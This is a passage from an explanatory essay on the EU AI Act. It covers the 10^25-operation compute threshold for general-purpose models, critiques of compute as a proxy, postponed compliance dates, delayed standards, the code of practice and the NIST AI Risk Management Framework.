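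Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators generally target the uses and consequences of AI, not its technical design, and use technical proxies such as computation only as a last resort. They also recommend looking at the whole chain of steps that leads to a harm. For example, someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs an idea, then genetic data, then a living organism, and finally a way to spread it. A language model may help with the early steps, but a regulator can still control access to dangerous materials and laboratories without measuring the model.

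Wang and colleagues accept a technical proxy when rules about uses and consequences are impractical, the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. There is a reasonable case that the EU's threshold meets these conditions for catastrophic risks, since penalties after a pandemic would come too late and a model that crosses the threshold faces extra scrutiny, not a ban. The case is much weaker for harms such as discrimination in hiring, which depend on how a system is used and which regulators can address by regulating that use.

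Wang and colleagues worry that computation thresholds could catch harmless climate models, but this objection doesn't apply to Article 51, which covers only general-purpose models. Their warning about evasion is harder to answer. EU rules on genetically modified crops target a particular technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers responded by using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, which may be just as risky. AI developers could similarly look for ways to build equally capable models with less training computation.

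### Why computation is easy to compare

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that computation is currently the best metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny. It correlates with capabilities and risks, and outsiders can verify it. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, whereas a capability index needs a finished model. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to training.

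Like watt-hours, however, operations measure an input, so twice the computation doesn't mean twice the capability. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of capability every year. Matching a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations in 2023 would then take only 5 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below the threshold.

Recital 111 counts only computation used before deployment. It leaves out the computation a model uses to reason at length before answering, although such reasoning can greatly improve its answers. Computation is an even poorer measure of risk than of capability, because two models developed with the same amount of it may differ in what they refuse to do, what tools they can use and how many people use them.

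Recital 111 acknowledges much of this. It says that computation was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the law took effect, and it describes the threshold as initial. It says the Commission should supplement the threshold with benchmarks and adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve. The Act uses an approximation because people may learn the full range of a model's capabilities only after its release.

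Revising the threshold has been slow. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that prioritised reviewing the threshold that year but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to a change. The July amendments left it at 10^25.

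Part of the difficulty is that the threshold could serve either to single out the most advanced models or to track a fixed danger. The Commission has said that updates should keep singling out the most advanced models. That would help a regulator with a small staff, but a model could then leave the class without becoming any safer, much as a chatbot's AILuminate grade can change when other models improve. If a model trained with 10^25 operations can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so after stronger models are released. A fixed threshold would track a fixed danger better, but it would cover more models every year, and algorithmic progress would still let some equally dangerous models stay below it.

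### Which duties apply in December 2026

The test based on computing power is already in force, but the main duties based on purpose are not. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

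The provider of the screening tool doesn't have to declare the tool's accuracy under Article 15 until December 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus moved the date from August 2026, partly because technical standards were late. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a screening tool before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without complying with the duty, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. In 2028, a private employer could therefore be choosing between a new tool with declared accuracy and an old one without it.

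Driverless taxis fall under different rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act applies directly to motor vehicles only in limited ways and relies on vehicle law to add requirements for AI. The amendments move machinery into the same group. For other products, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product law gives "equivalent or higher" protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be reduced. It will have to make this comparison without a unit for measuring protection.

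### Standards, the code of practice and NIST

European standards bodies are supposed to turn "appropriate accuracy" into something a provider can check. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. These standards are delayed, so providers still can't rely on a full set of them, and the Digital Omnibus cites the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Article 15 has no numerical bands like the safety integrity levels for industrial machines. A single minimum accuracy could hardly suit both a tumour detector and a screening tool, so a general standard can more easily set rules for choosing and reporting metrics than fix one number.

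The main guide for general-purpose models is a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commission found the code adequate for demonstrating compliance and that Anthropic has signed it. Under the Digital Omnibus, developers can rely on the code, but it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

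The code names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It requires evaluations and describes suitable methods, including question sets, simulated tasks and adversarial testing. Signatories define their own risk levels based on what a model can do, and decide which levels are acceptable. Two developers can therefore both follow the code but accept different levels of risk from biological weapons.

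The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves even more to the user. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and applies to any AI system. An organisation first describes the setting in which it will use the system and the people the system could affect, then selects metrics for the most important risks. The framework does not prescribe a metric or an acceptable level of risk. An employer could use it to decide that overlooking qualified applicants matters more than shortlisting unqualified ones, and a hospital could use it to choose different measures for a diagnostic tool. Both would have followed the same procedure, but their results would have no common scale.
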